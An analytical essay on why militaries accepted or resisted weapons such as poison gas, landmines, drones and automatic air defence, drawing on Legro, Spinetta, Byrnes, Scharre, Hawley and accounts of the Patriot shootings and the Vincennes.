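Officers on both sides of the First World War found poison gas repellent. Berthold von Deimling, the German general whose corps released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, later wrote that poisoning the enemy like rats had disgusted him, but he went ahead because the attack might win the town. The British corps commander Charles Ferguson called gas cowardly, but said his side must copy the Germans if it could not win otherwise. The British released their own chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres.

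Gas then disappointed the armies that used it, and by the 1930s their complaints were mostly practical. Legro found that British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with gas, the privileges of the special gas companies and the way it complicated battles. The Army also looked down on technical officers in general. German officers valued fast manoeuvre, but gas slowed troops and would have clogged supply lines. The Royal Air Force could have dropped gas, but preferred to use the space on its aircraft for explosives and incendiaries.

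Britain and Germany never used gas against each other in the Second World War, although both had prepared to. There were ample reasons besides conscience, and Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, lists several on the German side. Many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when war began, raw materials ran short, and early victories made gas seem unnecessary. The armed forces also feared Allied retaliation. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan gassed Chinese troops, neither of whom could retaliate with gas. This suggests that the fear of retaliation mattered.

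American conduct in the Pacific suggests that the stigma against gas still had some influence. Allied troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Gas might have been useful there, so poor performance does not fully explain why the Americans did not use it. However, soldiers did not make that decision. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first.

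### Legro's comparison

Legro's 1994 article is the most systematic attempt to explain why some of these restraints held. He compared what Britain and Germany did with submarines, the bombing of civilians and poison gas, all of which governments had condemned between the wars. Because all the cases come from the same war, different stakes cannot explain the different outcomes. Both governments also wanted restraint at the start, so Legro could concentrate on why some accidents led to escalation and others did not.

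Legro tested four explanations. In Clausewitz's idea of friction, accidents are the random product of confusion. The "security dilemma" predicts escalation when each side fears that the other will gain by striking first. Traditional organisation theory predicts that armed forces will press for every weapon they have routines for using. Legro's own theory is that a military's culture, meaning its beliefs about the best way to fight, determines which accidents happen and how the military responds to them.

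In 1939 a German and a British submarine captain treated enemy liners very differently. On the evening of 3 September a German submarine torpedoed the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. The weather was clear, and the captain had just been ordered to follow the rules, because Hitler hoped to avoid a wider war. But Germany's submarine force had trained its crews to attack trade and never to miss an opportunity. In December the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen at 2,000 yards. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, so Salmon's captain could lawfully have sunk it. Instead he surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required for civilian liners, and a German aircraft drove him off.

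In the air, by contrast, Britain was quicker to escalate than Germany. British bombers struck the German town of Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly by accident, and Germany did not retaliate. The Luftwaffe saw its main job as defeating enemy air forces and supporting the army. When twelve German bombers strayed over London on 24 August, Britain sent about 100 aircraft to Berlin the next day. The RAF had taught since the First World War that bombing could break a nation's will, and its founder, Hugh Trenchard, rated the effect on morale at twenty times the physical damage.

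Both sides in the Second World War tried hard to avoid escalating to gas warfare. When German troops suffered mustard gas casualties in Poland in 1939, their generals assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the gas to be used. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs at Bari, Italy. The raid killed some 1,000 civilians, many of them through the gas, and the Allies tried to hide the cause.

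Legro scores the cultural theory as fitting all seven of his cases, organisation theory as fitting three, and friction and the security dilemma as fitting two each. His scoring is generous in one case, where a British submarine sank another British submarine by mistake. He counts this as a success for the cultural theory because British crews had trained to attack warships, but the accident broke no taboo.

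The main objection to Legro's cultural explanation is that strategy could have produced most of the same results. Hitler wanted peace with Britain in the summer of 1940, which gave him a reason not to bomb its cities. George Quester has suggested that Churchill may have bombed Berlin to draw German bombers away from the airfields of a hard-pressed Fighter Command. Legro answers that German restraint continued after it was clear that Britain would fight on, and that Fighter Command was in less trouble on 24 August than two weeks later. His replies are reasonable, but they depend on what leaders were thinking in particular weeks, and he admits that the evidence on Churchill is incomplete. Culture explains the most in cases where it led a force to act against its own interest, as when the Royal Navy ignored the obvious weapon against Japan.

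Legro's findings are also weaker evidence about conscience than they first appear. He shows that armed forces kept to the rules where they had little wish to break them, not that moral feeling restrained a force that wanted to use a weapon. A navy can believe that submarines are a poor way to win without thinking them immoral, and when the German air force held back from bombing London, it did not do so out of pity.

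### Mines, from Yorktown to the Baltic

The anti-personnel mine is the closest older equivalent to an autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it long after the person who laid it has gone. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts mines among the defensive autonomous weapons already in service. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate general James Longstreet forbade a subordinate to leave buried shells behind a retreating army because he did not think this was a "proper or effective" way to fight. His government allowed such shells to defend a position or slow a pursuit, and Confederate troops laid more of them as the war went badly. When the shells injured his men in Georgia in 1864, the Union general William Sherman called their use murder.

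In April 1996, fifteen retired American commanders signed an open letter in the New York Times asking President Clinton to support a ban on anti-personnel mines. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They called a ban humane and "militarily responsible". Mines maim civilians for decades after a war, and they had killed many American soldiers in Vietnam. The signatories did not think American forces needed them.

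Retired generals had written a letter supporting a ban on landmines, but serving commanders disagreed. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep mines, mainly to defend South Korea, and Clinton declined to sign the treaty that other states concluded in 1997. More than 160 countries joined it, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Many members gave up little by joining, because they expected no invasion and could fight abroad without mines. Campaigners and diplomats had also done much more than soldiers to bring the treaty about, so the letter is evidence that a ban had some military support, but only weak evidence that this support led to the treaty.

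Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russian territory, to decide in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty. Their governments now saw a greater need for mines, even though the injuries mines cause had not changed since these countries joined.

### Conscience and usefulness

In none of these cases did soldiers' moral objections alone keep a weapon out of use when its owners believed they needed it. Deimling and Ferguson are the clearest examples, because each said that gas was wrong and then used it. Moral feeling alone seems to govern only single shots, such as the one Graves did not fire, where refusing did his army almost no harm. Restraint lasted longer when officers also thought the weapon clumsy or dangerous to their own side, and with gas the fear of retaliation helped. The use of flamethrowers but not gas in the Pacific is the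 best hint that stigma could add something of its own, though there a president had promised not to use gas first.

However, moral dislike of a weapon can affect how useful it is. Legro points out that armed forces put money and attention into methods that suit their culture, which then look more practical than the ones they have neglected. A weapon that officers find distasteful may therefore perform badly because it gets few trials and poorly trained crews. Such neglect can also leave a force vulnerable. The Royal Navy thought so little of submarines that it never tested its sonar against them properly, and it entered the war in 1939 believing that it could find them.

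The debate over autonomous weapons already shows the same mix of moral and practical judgment. Ramos objects to their use in the street, where he thinks they will fail, but tolerates it over the ocean, where he thinks they may work. The Australian article accepts automatic defence against missiles, which crews badly need, but opposes letting machines decide to kill people. In ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the organisation's law and policy blog, the proposed ban likewise covers autonomous weapons directed at people. Soldiers give up little by supporting that limit as long as they doubt that such weapons work. If infantry units find that drones that hunt people on their own help keep soldiers alive, supporting the limit will mean giving up something valuable, as Finland and Poland would have done by keeping their promise on mines.

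## How did pilots respond to aircraft without pilots?

Aircraft without pilots can make pilots' own skills unnecessary. Mines and poison gas offended some officers but did not have this effect. Pilots have led the US Air Force since it became a separate service in 1947, so it is a good place to look for any effect of professional identity on adoption. The service bought hundreds of remotely piloted aircraft and relied on them in two wars, but it gave their crews poor career prospects and was slow to automate their work.

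### An earlier threat to the cockpit

The Air Force had faced an uncrewed rival to its pilots once before, in the 1950s, when intercontinental missiles could do the job of nuclear bombers. The service's dominant officers at the time flew those bombers under General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013) describes how LeMay resisted the missiles. He argued that they would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field", but he also put them last among his command's funding priorities, which left little chance to gain that experience.

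General Thomas White, the service's vice-chief of staff, overruled LeMay in May 1954 and put the first of these missiles, the Atlas, at the top of the research list. White had spent much of his career as an attaché, where flying was a secondary duty. Spinetta thinks this made him more willing to accept harm to the bomber force. After becoming chief of staff in 1957, White created a separate career field for missile crews and ordered that their badge carry no pilot's wings. When a list of proposed brigadier generals contained too many bomber pilots, he returned it to LeMay, by then his deputy, and asked for a fairer one. By 1964, four years after the first missile squadrons became operational, the Air Force had six missile wings.

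White's success fits Rosen's theory that military change depends on new paths to promotion. However, White could argue that Soviet air defences were getting better at shooting down bombers. Advocates of drones could not make a similar argument after 2001, because the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan posed little threat to American fighter jets.

### Fighter pilots adopt the Predator

The Predator began outside the Air Force. Abraham Karem, a former Israeli aircraft designer, developed its predecessors, and the services had almost no say in its design. According to Grant, the war in Bosnia created the demand. In 1993, President Clinton wanted to know what Serbian forces were doing around Sarajevo, but satellites passed over too rarely and clouds blocked spy planes' cameras. In January 1994, a Pentagon office led by the Navy gave General Atomics a $37.1 million contract for ten aircraft.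 The Army sent some to the Balkans the next year and lost two, but the pictures were good enough to interest other services.

Fighter pilots then brought the Predator into the Air Force. General Ronald Fogleman, the chief of staff and a fighter pilot himself, thought the Army was managing the aircraft badly and persuaded the Pentagon to hand it over. He also needed it because the 1991 Gulf War had shown that the Air Force was short of reconnaissance aircraft, and its budget was shrinking. The service formed a Predator squadron in Nevada in 1995 and took over the Bosnian flights in September 1996. General John Jumper, another fighter pilot, pushed for better sensors and communications and backed arming the aircraft. A Predator first test-fired a Hellfire missile in January 2001 and fired one in combat over Afghanistan that October.

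Demand then grew faster than the Air Force could train crews. Defense Secretary Gates set a target of sixty round-the-clock patrols and paid for many of the aircraft from war funds rather than the Air Force's ordinary budget. By 2008 the Air Force had 121 Predators and had begun flying the Reaper, a larger aircraft that carries more weapons. Michael Donley, who became Air Force secretary that year, told Grant that the Air Force lacked the bases and infrastructure to grow any faster. To crew the aircraft, it reassigned pilots from other planes, many against their will.

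### One wing against twenty-six

Commanders who had to give up pilots to the Predator program often sent the ones they would miss least. One Predator commander called his team the "sick, lame, or lazy". General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, admitted in 2008 that personnel policy had turned drone crews into a "leper colony".

Schwartz created a career field for drone pilots, as White had done for missile crews, but their promotion rates did not improve. Two senators complained in 2012 that the share of drone officers who were promoted to major had fallen from 96 to 78 per cent in five years. The share in other career fields stayed between 91 and 96 per cent.

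Spinetta, an F-15 pilot who had also held a command in the drone force, counted the wing commands open to each group of pilots in 2013. A wing is a large unit made up of several squadrons, and a pilot who wants to become a general must normally command one. Every chief of staff of the previous fifty years had done so. Spinetta found 26 wing commands for fighter pilots, three for bomber pilots and one for drone pilots, even though the Air Force owned nearly twice as many drones as bombers.

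Officers who had flown only drones could not command even the single drone wing, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Candidates for wing command needed at least fifty flight hours in their category of aircraft within the past seven years, and the selection board had no category for drones. Only fighter pilots had ever commanded the Creech wing.

Spinetta's figure of 26 is a count of posts that fighter pilots controlled, including several test wings and an air base in Turkey, so it somewhat overstates the number of fighter wings. Haste also explains part of the imbalance. The Air Force put most of its drones in one place so that it could expand quickly, and the Creech commander ended up with eight squadrons, when a fighter wing usually has two or three. But haste does not explain the rule on flying hours. Missile crews had six wings within four years of their first operational squadron, while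 drone crews still had only one nearly eighteen years after theirs.

### Why drone crews wanted to leave

Byrnes (2015) reports in *Dark Horizon* that by 2015 nearly 70 per cent of drone pilots planned to leave. Byrnes, an Air Force captain, surveyed 114 pilots and sensor operators who worked with the Predator, the Reaper and the RQ-170, a reconnaissance drone. He interviewed some of them and checked their claims against records. He attributed the departures to overwork, a service culture biased towards traditional flying, and leaders' reluctance to support the crews' own attempts to improve their situation.

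Overwork among drone crews was already well known. Their complaints about culture were often about status, and respondents repeatedly called themselves "second class citizens". Some complaints were based on written rules. Drone crews who launched their aircraft from a base under rocket attack logged "combat support" hours, while the crews of piloted aircraft overhead logged combat hours and could earn better medals. At one promotion board in 2014, about 7.5 per cent of the drone pilots won a place at a residential staff college, compared with 24.1 per cent of the fighter pilots.

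The third cause has most to do with autonomy. Captain Brandon Magnuson's squadron used spreadsheets to time its holding patterns before a strike, so he wrote a program that read the aircraft's position and showed the pilot when to turn towards the target. Another pilot, Captain Curt Wilson, proposed using automation so that each aircraft would no longer need its own pilot. Some leaders reasonably asked who would maintain Magnuson's software if he left, and he found a company to do it. Others feared that if software made the decisions too simple, the work would no longer count as flying. Byrnes blames this attitude for the failure of both projects.

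Some drone pilots wanted to relax the rule of one pilot per aircraft, even though their jobs depended on it. The resistance came from leaders attached to traditional flying. Exhaustion probably helps to explain the pilots' view, since they were short of sleep and understaffed and had good reason to let a computer handle routine circling.

Byrnes's survey had no comparison group from other aircraft, so it cannot show that drone crews were unhappier than transport crews, for example. His three causes are categories of complaint, and he did not measure how many departures each one produced. He had also worked with Magnuson on software development, so he had a stake in the account. He does offer rival explanations. The drone career field was young and had few officers senior enough to command. When the F-22 fighter was new, its squadrons also received commanders from other aircraft, and an F-22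 pilot told him that nobody seemed to resent it.

### Joystick or mouse

*How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014) compares the Air Force's Predator with the Army's Gray Eagle. The two aircraft look almost the same to a layman, but the Army made almost the opposite choices about who would control its aircraft and how. An Air Force officer in a flight suit sat in a mock cockpit in the United States and flew the Predator with a joystick. An enlisted soldier used a keyboard and mouse to tell the Gray Eagle where to go, and the aircraft took off and landed by itself.

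These choices affected how many aircraft one person could handle. Because the Gray Eagle needed so little steering, the Army planned a control station from which one operator would run two at once. The Air Force had tried something similar on a limited scale, and its crews found the controls frustrating and the workload too heavy. Better controls might have solved this. Gates ordered the Air Force to spend nearly $50 million on the problem in 2010, but Scharre reports that it failed to comply. Some in the Air Force regarded an aircraft without its own pilot as "out of control".

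Army culture also limited the use of uncrewed aircraft. The Army sent operators to war with their aircraft, although they could have flown them from home as the Air Force did. For each operator abroad, it needed about two more in the United States so that they could take turns deploying. An internal study in 2011 found that the Army could provide much more surveillance, at very low cost, if the soldiers at home also flew missions. The Army declined, and Scharre explains that soldiers' pride and identity depend on deploying to war.

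Each service therefore automated or outsourced whatever its members did not regard as the core of their profession. The comparison is unusually good evidence that culture mattered, because the aircraft used the same underlying technology and the two services were fighting the same wars. But Scharre had recently worked on uncrewed systems in the defence secretary's office, which was pressing both services to change. He also concedes that the Army had a bureaucratic motive, because it feared having to hand its drones over to the Air Force if it flew them the Air Force's way. The comparison covers only flying, and in both services a person still decided when to fire.

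### Did Air Force culture help or hinder?

Fighter generals fought to obtain the Predator and then armed it, although Scharre and Byrnes describe an Air Force that resisted drones. Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at RAND, concluded in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019 that competing norms within the Air Force explain its "uneven and halting" approach to the aircraft. In her account, culture helped cause both the progress and the delays.

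Grant's interviews suggest that Air Force crews respect an aircraft that reliably hits its targets, so a drone could earn respect in the same way as a fighter. The Reaper got a poor reputation at first because its crews had not yet worked out their tactics and often held up attacks by other aircraft at the service's main training range in Nevada. But the Air Force expects its crews to keep improving their tactics. Grant thinks this habit, together with lessons from the Predator's shortcomings, gave the service the patience to get the Reaper right. He rates the Reaper's adoption as strong and that of the Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018, as weak.

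Most of Grant's sources were senior Air Force officers, and he is an Air Force lieutenant colonel himself. Fogleman was defending his own record when he told Grant that the Air Force had never felt threatened by drones. Colonel Houston Cantwell, who had flown both F-16s and drones, said that many junior officers respected the Reaper but many senior leaders did not consider it credible. Grant found that people other than fighter pilots also kept drone crews' status low. The Air Force twice tried to get awards approved for the crews but failed because the Army and Pentagon leaders objected.

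Some of the delay may have had little to do with pilots. *Reluctant innovators?* (2020), an article on how the United States became a drone power, argues that organizations such as intelligence agencies can adopt some technologies faster because they have flatter structures. That complicates any comparison between the Air Force and the CIA, which had a different structure as well as no fighter pilots.

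When money became tight, the Air Force cut its drone programmes but kept the F-35 fighter as its top priority. In 2012 it cancelled the planned successor to its Predators and Reapers and reduced its planned Reaper purchases from 48 a year to 24. It also proposed to send some new Global Hawks straight from the factory into storage. The cuts had a military justification, because the wars were winding down and slow drones would not survive long against a modern air defence. But Jeffrey Smith, whose survey of Air Force officers Byrnes cites, found that fighter pilots were the only group that wanted drones to be the lowest budget priority. This fits Shanahan's remark that the service would accept drones only if crewed fighters did not suffer.

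### The Navy gets a tanker

The US Navy came close to adopting a drone that could have competed with its fighters. The X-47B was an experimental jet without a cockpit. It was the first aircraft to land on a carrier autonomously and the first to refuel autonomously in flight. It touched down on the same spot so consistently that it dented the armoured deck. Supporters hoped it would lead to a stealthy aircraft that could strike targets more than 1,000 nautical miles away, much farther than the carrier's fighters could reach.

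The Navy cancelled the programme in 2015 and turned to the MQ-25 Stingray, an unarmed drone that refuels other aircraft. Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch (2022), in *Winged Luddites*, blame the culture of naval aviators. Two of the three officers had flown in Navy F/A-18 fighters, so they were criticising their own community. They argue that aviators held many of the Navy's senior commands and protected the crewed fighter by cancelling, delaying or limiting whatever might replace it. The MQ-25 fits this explanation because it makes crewed fighters more useful.

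The officers also counted graduates of the Navy's elite fighter and test-pilot schools, who made up nearly 52 per cent of the leaders of the officers' own air wing but only 19.9 per cent of all naval aviators. These figures show that the Navy promotes its best pilots, as one would expect, but not who cancelled the X-47B or why. The officers' evidence on motive is thin. They quote a Boeing employee who said that an earlier joint programme with the Air Force ended because the drone was too good and would have disrupted sales of the F-35. Boeing had built one of the competing drones, so the employee was not neutral. According to official accounts, the programme ended because the two services could not agree on what the aircraft should do.

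Cost and caution could have produced the same result even if culture had played no part. Refueling is an easier first job for a carrier drone than attack, because an error is less likely to kill the wrong people. The cultural explanation would be stronger if the Navy still refused an armed version after the tanker had proved reliable.

### Apaches and Shadows

Army helicopter crews define themselves as pilots, though the Army's other soldiers may not. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) describes how these crews worked with drones over almost twenty years. He served as an Army aviation officer in a squadron that took part.

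The Army first tried the idea in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN sent armed and unarmed drones with Apache attack helicopters. The unit kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. The drones could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages over the horizon. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when either kind of aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together. These are his figures for his own unit, and it is unclear what counted as success, but they suggest that helicopter crews had no fixed objection to drones that helped them.

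In 2014 the Army began to pair Apaches with a different drone, the RQ-7 Shadow, in the same squadrons. The Army was retiring its old scout helicopters and needed another aircraft to scout for the Apaches. The Shadow was familiar, and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. But it took a long time to launch and could not fly in some wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were already busy, and the controls gave them one more thing to troubleshoot. Infantry units had valued the Shadow for simple surveillance, but a former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

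Some squadrons went to war without their Shadows because they had better surveillance aircraft in the theatre. This was a sensible judgement about a poor machine, not algorithm aversion. The cultural problem was higher up in the Army, which kept the scheme going until 2025 at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, although Steckler says its failure quickly became clear.

Steckler gives two reasons why the pairing lasted: the Army rewarded officers who persisted and reported success, and junior leaders had no good way to report that it did not work. His squadron won a prize as the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Army publications still praised the pairing in 2024, months after the service had announced plans to end it. The Army's inventory and awards made it look as if its helicopter crews had embraced drones. Culture can therefore prolong the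 official adoption of a bad system as well as delay the adoption of a good one.

Steckler also thinks helicopter culture led the Army to choose the wrong role for the drone. Planners treated the Shadow as a scout for the Apache, and one officer wanted its operators to acquire "a gun pilot mentality". Few asked whether drones might do some of the Apache's work. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, rejected calls for a larger drone fleet. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said.

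### The wingmen arrive

The US Air Force is testing two drones that fly like fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and they are meant to accompany crewed jets as wingmen. Both first flew in 2025. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that software from Shield AI had flown several of them in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Early in December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the General Atomics aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile.

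The Air Force has given its fighter pilots a senior role in directing drones. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled an Anduril drone from the cockpit for the first time. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct the drones in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) explains that the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone high-level directives. The Predator was flown with a joystick, whereas this pilot tells the drone what to do and the software works out how to fly, a large change that need not affect who decides to fire.

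The arrangement also gives the service a reason to keep buying crewed fighters. Spataro and his co-authors anticipated this in 2022, pointing out that a drone that needs a crewed fighter beside it cannot replace that fighter. The usual justification for keeping the supervisor close by is that an enemy will jam long-distance links. The three officers doubted this, citing studies in which groups of autonomous drones remained effective after losing up to 90 per cent of their communications, and in which direct human intervention made them fight worse. They also noted that an algorithm had beaten a human fighter pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights. Simulations leave out a lot, and a pilot nearby may notice things that a drone's sensors miss. Even so, the officers suggested that a modified radar plane or an existing fighter could do the supervising, at least for a while.

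Test flights reveal little about what ordinary fighter pilots think of the wingmen. The crews belong to a programme their leaders want to succeed, and the Apache squadrons showed how misleading official enthusiasm can be. Larger exercises should be more informative. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans to fly the drones with crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. Byrnes reports that when Reapers did unexpectedly well in an earlier virtual exercise, the director threatened to remove them. It will be worth watching whether squadrons ask for the wingmen again after an exercise.

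Steckler expects that aircraft the size of the wingmen will soon be able to carry the computers and sensors that capable autonomy requires, which small battlefield drones cannot yet do. Technical limits would then be a weaker reason for keeping the wingmen in a supporting role. If the Air Force then bought fewer crewed fighters to pay for wingmen, that would be better evidence of acceptance than any test flight. Byrnes raised a similar choice in 2015, asking whether the Air Force would give up one batch of F-35s to renew its drone fleet.

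## Why did navies and armies accept automatic air defence?

The US Navy chose an unarmed tanker over an armed carrier drone, but for decades it has let its Phalanx guns fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. The US Army's Patriot missile battery, which entered service in 1984, can also fire by itself. Neither weapon met nearly as much resistance as drones met from pilots, so a general dislike of automation among officers cannot explain the pilots' behaviour.

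### What the crew does

Patriot's radar scans the sky, and its computer classifies each object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the battery cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, complains that automatic mode is almost all or nothing. It gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement, although they can still abort a missile in flight.

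Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers, tracks many aircraft at once, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Aegis can automate much of the sequence from tracking to firing, but the crew can keep the decision to fire. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, a supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing and the captain turned a key.

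Phalanx is the last defence against whatever gets past the longer-range missiles. A crew can leave it in automatic mode and still prevent it from firing. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Vincennes had one working Phalanx that day, set to automatic with "hold fire" on.

Patriot had an automatic mode, in which the system makes the decision to fire, for seven years before crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's first guidance told them not to use it. The contractor had adapted the mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a more crowded sky, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous aircraft reliably. Crews switched to automatic during the war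 because semi-automatic mode was too slow against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles.

### Speed, safety, targets and status

Speed is the best-documented reason crews accepted automatic fire. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, agrees that people cannot manage each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile, and that a large salvo would overwhelm them. Predator crews usually had time to decide, so they had little to gain by letting the aircraft choose when to fire.

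Automatic air defence also protects the people who switch it on. If Phalanx fires too late, the sailors who run it may die. Safety helped win support for the Predator too, but distance already protected its crews, whereas a ship's crew is protected by letting the weapon fire automatically.

Automatic air defences usually shoot at missiles, which have nobody aboard, though Patriot and Aegis can also shoot at aircraft with people in them. Shooting down a missile raises none of Ramos's worries about a child crouching by a road. This may explain why few soldiers objected on moral grounds, but it does little to explain the contrast with pilots. The pilots who resisted drones mostly argued about flying, careers and budgets, and seldom about whom the Predator killed.

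Automatic air defence took no admired job away from anyone. Nobody had built a reputation on shooting down ballistic missiles manually. Ship captains and air defence officers kept their commands, and Patriot's new mode gave the Army a mission it could not otherwise perform. Fighter pilots, by contrast, stood to lose their place in the cockpit. Status explains well why aviators and ships' crews in the US Navy reacted differently to automation, even though they served the same admirals. However, this explanation is inferred from comparing the two groups, and early Phalanx crews might have given other reasons.

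All four reasons apply to missile defence, which makes them hard to separate, but the change in Patriot's use between 1984 and 1991 helps a little. The Army, its air defence branch and the status of its officers stayed much the same, while the main target changed from aircraft to much faster missiles, and delegation followed. Status may therefore explain why nobody resisted delegation, but speed and the type of target better explain its timing.

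### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado. The computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide, their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had learned to trust the classification.

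Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare and thought he could still decide whether to fire, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

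An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and almost certainly stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same period, tracked by up to 60 batteries. The computers therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and even an error rate of one in a million would have produced a few mistakes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also worked very badly, as it had in training exercises. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, designed for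 heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to conditions in which there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

### What Patriot crews had learned

In 2004 Army general Michael Vane, who suspected that crews lacked vigilance, asked the Army Research Laboratory how they could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the investigators' files, interviewing people and watching crews train, and traced the problem to much earlier causes.

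Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture that valued "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This culture grew out of Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds in 1991. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army considered them ready once they could perform them smoothly. After 1991 it also shortened their training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley calls the result automation bias. In his view, a weapon with a badly trained supervisor is fully automatic in practice, whatever its settings.

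Hawley has a stake in the question, because he had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootings proved him right. But the Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, and the Army's own investigators criticised the "rote drills".

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and operators first try it when it is too late to change much. The study gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, which made Patriot's reputation. A Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia after a timing error, which grew the longer the computer ran, disrupted a Patriot battery's tracking. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long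 without restarting it. Better training alone would not have saved the soldiers, because the engineers needed to know how crews used the system.

The two explanations are compatible. Hawley himself criticises the same purchasing process, and bad software is most dangerous when its users trust it. Culture best explains why Patriot crews trusted a machine that others feared. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots disliked flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them. Pilots and crews judged the same weapon from different evidence, and only the pilots were at risk from a mistake.

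It is less clear whether anyone could have prevented the shootings. Paul Scharre, who compared the Predator with the Gray Eagle, has called them "normal accidents", a term for failures that become inevitable when a system is very complex and each step quickly triggers the next. Hawley uses the term too. *Machine Failing* partly accepts the term for the phantom missile, which was hard to foresee, but objects that crews and pilots already knew about most of the identification problems.

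The strongest resistance to automatic mode came from outside the Patriot units. After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the rule effectively ended Patriot's use in the war, though no more missiles came. Similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army was teaching operators to question the computer's classifications, but it had not lengthened their training much, and crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests when something unscripted happened.

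### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Aegis recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and sent a civilian identification code throughout. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

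The mistake began when one operator briefly picked up a military code and attributed it to the aircraft, which he reported as an F-14. The code probably came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's distance. In the last minute or so, another crewman began calling out that the aircraft was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed the report on without checking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his crewmates. One officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

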